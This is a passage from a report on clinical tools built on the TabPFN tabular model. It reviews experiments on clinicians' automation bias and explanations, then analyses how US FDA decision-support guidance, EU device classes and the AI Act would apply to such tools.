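*From Algorithm to Bedside* includes "Were patients like mine studied?" among seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical tool. If the tool is built on TabPFN, a clinician should also ask this about the patients in the context table, who may come from different hospitals than the test patients.

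A clinician who checks a model's predictions against her own estimates and rejects every one that differs will catch many errors, but she will never learn anything new from the model. This limit applies whether or not the model is opaque.

A clinician using a short logistic regression could also check its reasoning. With TabPFN, she gets at most a post-hoc explanation, such as a SHAP chart.

### A wrong potassium value

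Suppose potassium is one of the twelve columns in the invented pneumonia tool. A 74-year-old man comes in with mild pneumonia, and some red blood cells in his blood sample burst on the way to the laboratory. They leak potassium, so the analyser reports 6.9 mmol/L instead of his true 4.2. The laboratory adds a comment that the sample is damaged, but the tool reads only the number. It predicts a 31% risk of intensive care and flags him because the threshold is 20%. With the correct value, it would have predicted 14% and not flagged him.

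If the model shows only a score, the doctor sees "31%, high risk, consider intensive care review." The man is sitting up and eating, so the score seems too high, but she can't tell whether it is wrong or reflects something she has missed. To find out, she would have to check twelve values in his record, with no indication that she should start with potassium.

A SHAP chart might start at 15%, the average risk in the context table, then add 12 points for potassium and 4 for everything else, for a total of 31%. This draws the doctor's attention to the right value. She may wonder why a man with normal kidneys has a potassium of 6.9, or she may reason that high potassium is dangerous, so 31% makes sense. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes another way to misread such a chart, which is to assume it shows how the prediction would change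 if the patient's value changed. That assumption is safe only for additive models, where the effect of one variable doesn't depend on the others. The doctor might subtract 12 points and expect a risk of 19% with normal potassium, but the tool would give 14%.

A third display lists similar patients from the context table. Suppose that three of the five most heavily weighted patients needed intensive care, and four of the five had kidney failure. If the screen shows only "3 of 5 similar patients needed intensive care", the wrong prediction looks better supported. If it also shows their creatinine next to the current patient's, the clinician can see that he isn't like them.

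Evidence on showing clinicians example cases alongside a prediction is mixed. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, showed ten oncologists a risk of lung cancer relapse predicted from patient records, along with past patients who had influenced the prediction. The examples confused or misled seven of the oncologists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found displays of similar cases helpful. The results may differ because a radiologist can compare two scans at a glance, while comparing two patients across twelve columns takes more effort.

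The last option is a warning: "Potassium 6.9 is higher than in 99% of earlier patients, but creatinine is normal. Check the sample." This points her to the error, and the manufacturer can program it without knowing how the network works. She repeats the test, gets 4.2, and the tool now predicts a 14% risk. But if the damaged sample had read 5.4, the value would have been too ordinary to trigger a warning, and the predicted risk might still have been too high.

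### The Michigan experiment and an earlier one

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestions too readily, or to miss problems it doesn't flag. In a 2023 experiment on this bias, published in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice a faulty model, as regulators had suggested.

In a study described by The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Two cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, and six came with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of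 the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them, so the heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the loss. The heatmaps were meant to make the fault obvious, for instance by highlighting low bone density, which has no bearing on pneumonia, and Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice it.

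A heatmap on an X-ray is rather different from a SHAP chart. An earlier experiment on choosing antidepressants, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, included some explanations that were closer to a SHAP chart because they listed the patient's features. Clinicians chose correctly 35.7% of the time with no recommendation and 26.2% of the time with a wrong recommendation plus a feature-based explanation. Other types of explanation had no significant effect, and no type of explanation changed accuracy when the recommendation was correct.

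### Recent experiments with patient records

Few of the newer experiments used scores computed from patient records, and none of those described here used a tabular foundation model. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) came closest to real conditions in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six sepsis cases, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the doses. The researchers had invented all six recommendations, two of which were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low.

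The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. The screen showed explanations, including the most important variables and the three most influential training examples. Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors found that they looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look at the explanations more or go back to the patient's chart more often. They seem to have caught the errors by comparing the recommended dose with the one they would have given.

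In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 oncologists how long three patients with advanced lung cancer would live, before and after showing them a prediction supposedly from a black-box model. The share of accurate answers rose by 20.9 percentage points, from 54.9%. The researchers had built the prediction around the same index they used to judge accuracy, so the gain shows that the oncologists adopted the number, and they might also have adopted a wrong one. The oncologists' recommendations about palliative care and advance care planning hardly changed.

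*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* included wrong advice from a tool that recommends whether to admit or discharge a patient. Depending on the comparison, 11 or 15 of 23 clinicians followed the wrong advice, and adding an explanation did not prevent this.

### Hiding a doubtful prediction

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians decide as they would without a tool when the tool withholds predictions that are probably wrong. Each of the 259 clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The model scored each of three causes of respiratory failure from 0 to 100, using the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics. About half the clinicians saw every score. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you"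 in place of the wrong ones.

| For conditions the model got wrong | No AI | Wrong score shown | Wrong score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatment back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

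Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong score. A real tool can't do that, so its benefit would probably be smaller. The result also matters for a pneumonia tool that declines to predict for dialysis patients. The tool should warn the doctor that the patient could still be at high risk, and the manufacturer should test whether doctors act on the warning.

### Images and chatbots

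There is much more evidence on images and chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial with a real model that was rarely wrong.

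*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases, and for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions before and after seeing a chatbot's answer and the sources it cited.

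| Advice | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% of images rated correctly, down from 79.7% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 45.5% rated correctly, down from 82.3% |
| Lung pathology | In 12 of 120 cases, pathologists did worse by adopting the error |
| ChatGPT with planted errors | Average score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors given no planted errors |
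| Chatbot with citations | Physicians gave up 17 of 48 correct answers |

The ChatGPT figure understates the effect of a planted error because the average includes three cases without one. If those cases were unaffected, the doctors scored about 23 points lower on the three cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

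Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported the chatbot's answer. When the chatbot was wrong and no source seemed to support it, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a source did seem to support it, they did so in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so plausible errors may have both seemed better supported and been harder to reject. Still, the SHAP chart in the potassium case could mislead clinicians in the same way, because a medically sensible bar supports a wrong number. Overall, the chatbot raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

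None of these experiments can show whether clinicians lose skill by relying on a tool. The experiments by Jabbour, Festor and the Pakistani trial's researchers took each participant about 20 to 75 minutes, whereas skill would fade over months. In a company blog post, *The Case for Interpretable AI in Medicine*, Kalteis (2026) argues that doctors who get answers without reasons will lose their routine and struggle when the system is unavailable. This is plausible, but the post includes no measurements. To test it, a hospital would have to assess the same doctors working without the tool, both before they started using it and a year later, preferably alongside colleagues who never used it.

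### Safeguard or shifted blame

Manufacturers and hospitals often answer worries about opaque models by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision. Critics reply that this mainly determines whom people will blame. Kalteis, writing about chatbots, says that the treating clinician is accountable, but can supervise a system only if she can follow how it reaches its decisions. If that is right, a doctor who uses TabPFN is accountable but cannot supervise it.

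The best evidence that clinicians' checks work comes from Festor and colleagues and the lung pathology trial. In both, specialists did something close to their normal job and rejected most of the bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that testing specialists on familiar work matters a great deal. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, while all four that found no bias used experts on familiar tasks. Where experts on realistic tasks did show automation bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

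In the Michigan, mammogram and ChatGPT experiments, by contrast, qualified clinicians followed wrong advice within their own field. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, found that participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted 374 of the 748.

Festor and colleagues' result offers limited reassurance about risk scores. Their unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. A third of the advice was unsafe, far more than any hospital would accept. If only 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would, at the same rates, reject about 17 of them, along with 284 of the 980 safe ones. Some of those 284 rejections would reflect reasonable disagreement, since experts differ on doses in sepsis,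 but a tool that doctors overrule so often is unlikely to stay in use.

A doctor also knows the normal range for a dose, so an extreme one stands out, but she has no such reference for a patient's risk of admission to intensive care. A prediction of 31% for a man whose risk is 14% may strike her as a bit high, and she would probably not notice a prediction of 19%. If a new analyser or mislabelled records make every prediction a fifth too low, no single prediction will look wrong. The doctor's check is therefore a safeguard against impossible inputs and absurd outputs, but manufacturers cannot rely on it to catch poor calibration, whether or not the model is opaque.

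### Interface measures that help

The evidence supports a few changes to the screen, though most have modest effects. One is to show an absolute figure. In Parikh and colleagues' experiment, the share of accurate estimates rose by 27.4 percentage points when oncologists saw life expectancy in months, but by only 2.0 points when they read how the patient compared with their other patients. Because an absolute figure is more persuasive, the tool should show one only if it is well calibrated.

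*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, cites a study in which clinicians agreed with the AI more often when it gave instructions than when it presented neutral information. A manufacturer worried about automation bias could display "22% risk of intensive care within 48 hours" and leave out "consider intensive care review", but this would probably also reduce agreement with correct advice.

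The same review cites a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall but made it worse when the stated certainty was high. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians and regulators examined a heart attack risk model that reported 97% confidence for both a correct prediction and a false alarm. Neither source includes a test of the range of predictions that a tool could show by resampling its context table.

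*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites an experiment in which clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. But in one of the better studies in the imaging review, an AI prediction raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap made no significant difference (88.5%). In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff liked SHAP for a quick overview and wanted "what if" explanations for doubtful cases. A "what if" explanation would suit the potassium case, since the doctor could enter 4.2 and see the risk fall to 14%. However, the interviews recorded what staff preferred, not whether they caught more errors.

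*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. So it may matter less than one would expect whether clinicians form their own judgement before or after they see the AI's, at least for diagnosis with a chatbot. If they record their judgement before they see the prediction, the hospital can later check how often the tool changed a doctor's mind, and in which direction.

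Easy access to a senior colleague also looks useful. In the sepsis simulation, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. When these requests are counted, the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped or escalated rises from 83% to 92%, though the increase could be due to chance. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only when senior advice is available, a condition the manufacturer could include in the tool's instructions.

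## When the tool counts as a medical device and what must be disclosed

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device also depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations for themselves. Manufacturers of medical devices must comply with device law, which for most diagnostic software means satisfying the regulator before selling it. No device regulator examines software that falls outside the definition. The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software whose recommendations clinicians can check, so the same TabPFN tool could be exempt from device law in the United States but need an outside assessment in the EU.

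### The American exemption

American law defines a device by its intended use, so software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a device. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The most detailed reading of that exemption is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices. Software is exempt only if the manufacturer intends it to meet all four statutory criteria:

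1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
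4. It enables that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The exemption covers only tools for professionals, so a pneumonia tool that showed the 22% to the woman herself would be a device. After public comment, the US health secretary can also withdraw the exemption from a particular kind of software if that software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

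The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as failing the third criterion, so nearly every TabPFN tool would have failed it. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, complained that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute. The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The new guidance is not binding. A manufacturer may take another approach if clinicians can still review the basis of a recommendation, and a court could read the statute differently.

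### Inputs that make software a device

Most TabPFN tools take numbers from the patient record, which helps them meet the first two criteria. The FDA counts a single laboratory result, such as a potassium of 4.0 mmol/L, as medical information and repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but it acknowledges a continuum between the two.

Its examples show roughly which software counts as a device. Software that reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements from the record to spot a deteriorating patient is a device because it analyses a pattern, even though each measurement is a number in a table. The same goes for software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of troponin tests over 24 hours. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt.

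A routine preprocessing choice can therefore affect whether a tool counts as a medical device. The pneumonia tool uses the highest respiratory rate in the first four hours, which requires repeated measurements. A manufacturer that used only the rate on admission would have a stronger case that its tool is not a device.

The clinical relevance of each input also needs support from what the FDA calls well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed research. This requirement fits poorly with a method that appeals to developers because it can find the useful columns among hundreds. In one of the agency's examples, a cardiovascular risk tool becomes a device when its manufacturer adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. Adding such variants might well raise the AUROC, but that improvement would not by itself replace support from accepted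 sources.

### Risk over years and risk over hours

The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that offers a clinician information and options, such as a ranked list of treatments. Software that gives a specific diagnostic output or directive does not meet it. A risk tool usually gives one number, so on a strict reading it would not meet the criterion either.

Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA uses enforcement discretion when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. If the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce device law against it. This protects a manufacturer less than the exemption would, because the software may still legally be a device and the agency can change its policy without going to Congress. The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of contrasting examples.

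| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA treats as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same tool, predicting an event in the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant, for planning beforehand | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |
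| A care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

The calculation could be identical on both sides of each row. With TabPFN, a developer could turn the long-term cardiovascular tool into the 24-hour one by changing the label column of the context table, without changing the network. The two sides differ in how long the doctor has to think. The agency reasons that automation bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because the doctor has no time to consider other information.

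Software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis or a stroke and alerts a clinician is also a device because its output is time-critical, however well that output is explained. A tool that predicts further ahead can still be a device. The FDA also classes a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, and it gives no time limit for that prediction. What the clinician is meant to do with the result seems to matter more than how many hours ahead the tool predicts.

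The pneumonia tool predicts a need for intensive care within 48 hours and flags patients for review. It is almost certainly a device.

### What independent review requires

Suppose the manufacturer builds a second tool from the same hospitals' data to estimate the chance that a pneumonia patient will die within a year of going home. Doctors would use it to plan follow-up over several weeks, so they would have time to review a prediction. For the tool to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer provide four kinds of information on the screen or in the labelling (the documents that accompany the tool).

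| What the FDA recommends | What it could mean for the one-year tool |
|---|---|
| The intended use, user and patients | Adults leaving hospital after pneumonia; for their doctors; not for urgent decisions |
| The required inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | Each column with its unit and time of measurement, and whether it may be blank |
| A plain-language account of development and validation | The TabPFN version, the patients in the context table, and results in other patients |
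| What is known and unknown about this patient | "Lactate not measured"; "potassium unusually high for someone with normal creatinine" |

The manufacturer's account of how it developed and validated the tool should have three parts. The first summarises the general method, and the FDA's examples include machine learning. The second describes the data, so that a doctor can judge whether they represent her patients and whether the validation data were independent. The third reports the results of clinical studies, including any groups in which the tool's performance varies or has not been tested.

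For an older model, "the data" means the training data. A manufacturer using TabPFN v2 could truthfully write that the model learned from artificial tables, but that would not tell doctors whether the tool suits their patients. To serve its purpose, the description must cover the context table. It should state which hospitals and dates the records came from, the patients' ages and ethnic groups, and how the hospitals recorded the outcome.

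The patient-specific information is probably the most useful item at the bedside. The FDA mentions missing, corrupted and unexpected values, and a warning about an unexpected value would have exposed the damaged potassium sample. A TabPFN manufacturer could add that only 16 context patients were on dialysis, or show how much resampling the context table changes the prediction. Too much information would be less useful, so the agency advises putting the most decision-relevant information first and making the rest available on request. It adds that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the result.

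### Whether an opaque model can pass

None of these recommendations requires coefficients. The FDA asks for a plain-language description of complex and proprietary software just as it does for simple software, which suggests that complexity alone does not disqualify a model.

One of its examples points the other way. An imagined tool reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The use is not urgent, and the labelling clearly identifies the purpose, the users and the patients. The FDA still classes it as a device, for these reasons:

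- The doctor cannot tell which information the tool takes from the record or the radiologist's report.
- She has no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, such as how cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.
- She cannot see the key variables that influenced the recommendation.

The FDA bases its conclusion on all three faults together, so it is unclear whether the missing variables alone would have led to the same conclusion. A manufacturer can fix the other two faults with better documentation. But if the model is opaque, the manufacturer can supply the key variables only through a post-hoc explanation such as a SHAP chart, and the FDA doesn't say whether it would accept one.

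A chart made by filling in values can reasonably be said to meet the criterion, because it shows which columns moved this model's output for this patient, and the phrase "key variables that influenced the recommendations" requires little more. But the chart also depends on how the software removes a variable, and it gives the doctor another program's description of the prediction, which falls short of letting the doctor review the prediction's basis. Explanations also did little to stop clinicians relying on a faulty model in the Michigan experiment, and the criterion is meant to prevent that reliance.

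Other examples in the guidance suggest a route that suits TabPFN better. A COPD tool that analyses a patient's age and daily step count and suggests follow-up passes, partly because it shows the patient's figures next to those of similar patients from its database and flags days with missing data. A tool that ranks cancer drugs and, among other things, identifies the clinical studies that most closely match the patient also passes. A very similar tool for depression fails because it neither identifies the closest studies nor provides the full study reports.

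By analogy, a TabPFN tool could list the context patients who carried the most weight in the prediction, with their main values and outcomes. This list would reflect the calculation more closely in version 3 than in version 2, but it would not show why the network treats those patients as similar in either version. Because patient records are confidential, the manufacturer may be able to show only summaries.

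An opaque tabular model can probably meet the fourth criterion formally if the decision isn't urgent, the columns are familiar, and the manufacturer documents the context table properly and shows key variables and gaps for each patient. It is more doubtful whether the doctor then reviews the basis in any strong sense, because she still cannot follow the steps that lead to the percentage. If "basis" meant those steps, neither TabPFN nor a model built from several hundred boosted trees would meet the criterion. Logistic regression meets it on either reading, which is a practical reason to use it wherever it predicts about as well.

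The manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether its tool counts as a medical device. If it concludes that the tool is exempt, the FDA does not review the labelling before hospitals start using the tool. The hospital may then be the only outside party that ever checks whether the disclosure is adequate.

### Three TabPFN tools under the American criteria

The classifications below apply the FDA's examples by analogy. They are analysis, and the agency has not ruled on any of these uses.

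Several inputs to NIVPredict, the mask-ventilation tool, are changes over the first two hours of treatment, so they are closer to hourly oximetry than to a daily blood panel. Its output also bears on whether to put a patient on a ventilator within hours. This is very like the FDA's example of predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements. An American version would be a device, even though clinicians type in the values themselves. A better explanation on the screen would not change that, because clinicians would still lack time.

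A one-year prognosis tool is the most likely of the three to avoid regulation. The closest comparison is the lung transplant tool, which also estimates one-year mortality for planning. However, the FDA describes that tool as relying on published clinical evidence, whereas TabPFN would rely on a table of unpublished patient records. The agency might decide that such a table is not well understood and accepted for the purpose. If the agency did not object to the table, and the manufacturer met the independent-review criterion, the tool would probably qualify for enforcement discretion. It would lose that status if the manufacturer promoted it for deciding who gets an intensive-care bed that night.

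The last case is a tool that detects pancreatic cancer from metabolomics, the measurement of hundreds of small molecules in a sample such as blood. Laboratories usually measure them with mass spectrometry or nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy. If the tool takes in the spectra, it analyses a signal from a laboratory test, which is why the FDA treats software that diagnoses meningitis from spectroscopy of spinal fluid as a device.

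The tool would still be a device if the manufacturer tried to avoid the problem by having a laboratory convert the spectra into concentrations first, so that TabPFN received only an ordinary table. The concentrations would look like routine results, but most of the molecules have no accepted role in diagnosing pancreatic cancer, so the objection to the genetic variants would apply here too. The tool also outputs a specific diagnosis. It would be a device even though the decision is not urgent.

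### Disclosure rules for American patient records

Separate federal rules cover the electronic record systems in which many predictive tools run. The federal health-IT office, which certifies these systems, issued the HTI-1 rule in January 2024. From the start of 2025, the rule required developers of certified systems to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply as part of the system. The attributes include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the make-up of the training data, the results of external validation, and the schedule for updates. The list resembles what the FDA recommends for independent review, but the requirement applies whether or not the tool is a medical device.

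The rule has a large gap for tools from outside companies. If a hospital connects a manufacturer's TabPFN tool to its record system, the system must have a place to record the attributes, but the system's developer does not have to find them out. A literal account of the "training data" would also omit the patients whose records TabPFN uses as context.

In December 2025 the same office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these "model card" requirements and many other certification requirements. A hospital that wants the information would do better to write the attributes into its purchase contract than to rely on the federal rule. The contract can also name the context table.

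### Device classes in the European Union

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 covers software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment. Because the definition includes prediction and prognosis, it is hard to argue that a risk tool falls outside it. Showing clinicians the basis of a recommendation does not exempt the tool.

Devices fall into class I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest to highest risk. Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation designated by a member state, must assess the device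 before sale. Manufacturers of ordinary class I software declare compliance themselves.

A literal reading of Rule 11 would put much software in class III, because a wrong prediction about almost any seriously ill patient could contribute to a death. The official guidance from the EU's device authorities avoids this by making the class also depend on how directly the software affects the decision. In a critical situation, software that diagnoses or treats is in class III, software that "drives" clinical management is in IIb, and software that "informs" it is in IIa. A manufacturer therefore has a strong incentive to say that its tool only informs clinical management.

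The pancreatic cancer tool would fall under a parallel regulation on in vitro diagnostics, because its result comes mainly from tests on samples. That regulation uses classes A to D and puts tests for diagnosing or screening for cancer in class C, which also requires review by a notified body. The European classes in this table, like the American column, are this report's own analysis.

| Tool | United States | European Union |
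|---|---|---|
| Failure of mask ventilation | Device: repeated measurements and an urgent decision | Class IIb, possibly III |
| Death within one year | Probably enforcement discretion, if clinicians can review the basis | Class IIa for most uses |
| Pancreatic cancer from metabolomics | Device: laboratory signal or unaccepted inputs, and a specific diagnosis | Class C diagnostic |

The two systems differ most clearly on the one-year tool. An American manufacturer could sell it based on its own labelling, but a European manufacturer would first have to convince a notified body.

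A European hospital can make a device for its own use without review by a notified body if the device meets the general safety and performance requirements and the hospital documents its work and can justify that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. TabPFN suits this exemption because it needs so little engineering, and more hospitals may try to build their own tools as a result. The exemption no longer applies if the hospital passes the tool to another institution, even one with very similar patients.

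### Logging, transparency and human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Under the classifications above, all three tools are high-risk.

The system must automatically record events throughout its life so that others can trace how it behaved. The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. With TabPFN, a log of only the patient's values and the model's version would omit the context table, which also affects the prediction.

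The manufacturer must design the system so that the hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. They must also describe, "where applicable", any features that help to explain the output. The words "where applicable" imply that a high-risk system may lawfully lack such features.

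The system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The hospital must assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

As in the United States, the effect on opaque models depends on how one word is read, in this case "interpret". A TabPFN manufacturer can comply if it means knowing what 22% refers to, how well calibrated it is and when to disregard it. If it means knowing why this patient got 22%, the manufacturer can offer only post-hoc explanations. The Act's wording favours the weaker meaning, since it refers to interpreting the output and doesn't mention following the calculation.

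The Act's data rules fit in-context learning less well. They require training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. A context table is not used to fit any parameters, because the weights are already frozen. On a literal reading, the requirement therefore applies to the artificial tables, which represent no patients, and the data from the 800 real patients count only as input data. The hospital must ensure that input data are representative, to the extent that it controls them. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on this reading, because a notified body would probably examine the context table as if it were training data, given that the rule is meant to stop unrepresentative patients from distorting predictions.

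Patients get less from the Act than clinicians do. It gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation, but that right covers a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applies yet to AI in medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (16 June 2026) announced that Parliament had approved the measures behind the regulation, which simplify compliance while keeping the law's main provisions. Until the new date, a European manufacturer of a TabPFN tool has to comply only with device law, which already requires risk management, clinical evidence and instructions for use.

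### The reform of European device law

A further change could keep the AI Act's duties from ever applying directly to medical devices. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify both device regulations. An evaluation of the current framework had found that it led to unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). The proposal (Council of the European Union version) includes an estimate that small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the industry. Most of them have fewer than 50 employees, so the cost of an assessment weighs heavily on them.

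Two parts of the proposal matter most for tabular models. The first would move the device regulations to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so the high-risk duties would no longer apply to medical devices directly, though the Commission could write similar requirements into device law later. The second would revise Rule 11 so that some software falls into a lower class. The one-year prognosis tool is the most likely of the three to benefit. If it dropped to class I, no notified body would examine it, and Europe would treat it much as the United States does. The ventilation tool would gain little because it is used for patients in critical condition.

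By July, Oliver Schenk, the lead negotiator for Parliament's health committee, had published a draft report. The International Diabetes Federation responded in *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026), urging that patient safety stay at the core of the reform. The committee voted to adopt its position on 3 December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung reported that day in *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*.

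The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, criticised the result, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks, so it is not neutral. But its warning is fairly strong for models like TabPFN, because a clinician can't see from the screen weak points such as an unrepresentative context table or an outcome that hospitals recorded badly. An outside assessor might find them.

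The committee's vote does not change the law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, decide on an equal footing (European Parliament, 2025). Until they agree on a text, Rule 11 and the August 2028 date stand. A manufacturer starting work now cannot be sure whether the AI Act or device law will eventually impose its logging and oversight duties, but it would be surprising if neither did.

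### What the model supplier owes

These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer of the clinical tool, because US and European device law depends on a product's intended medical purpose, and a supplier such as Prior Labs provides a model that predicts from any table. Similarly, the FDA doesn't treat activity monitors as devices unless a company intends or markets them for a medical purpose. A supplier that advertised its model for diagnosing a particular cancer could become a device manufacturer itself, but publicising other people's research projects probably wouldn't make it one.

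The AI Act could also apply to the supplier through its rules on general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to those who build on the models, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The name "tabular foundation model" suggests that such a model would qualify.

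In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposed a more concrete test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. TabPFN v2 fails on both counts. Hollmann and colleagues trained it for two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. Even if each card had sustained 100 trillion operations a second, which is generous, the total would be

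8 × 1.2 million seconds × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²¹

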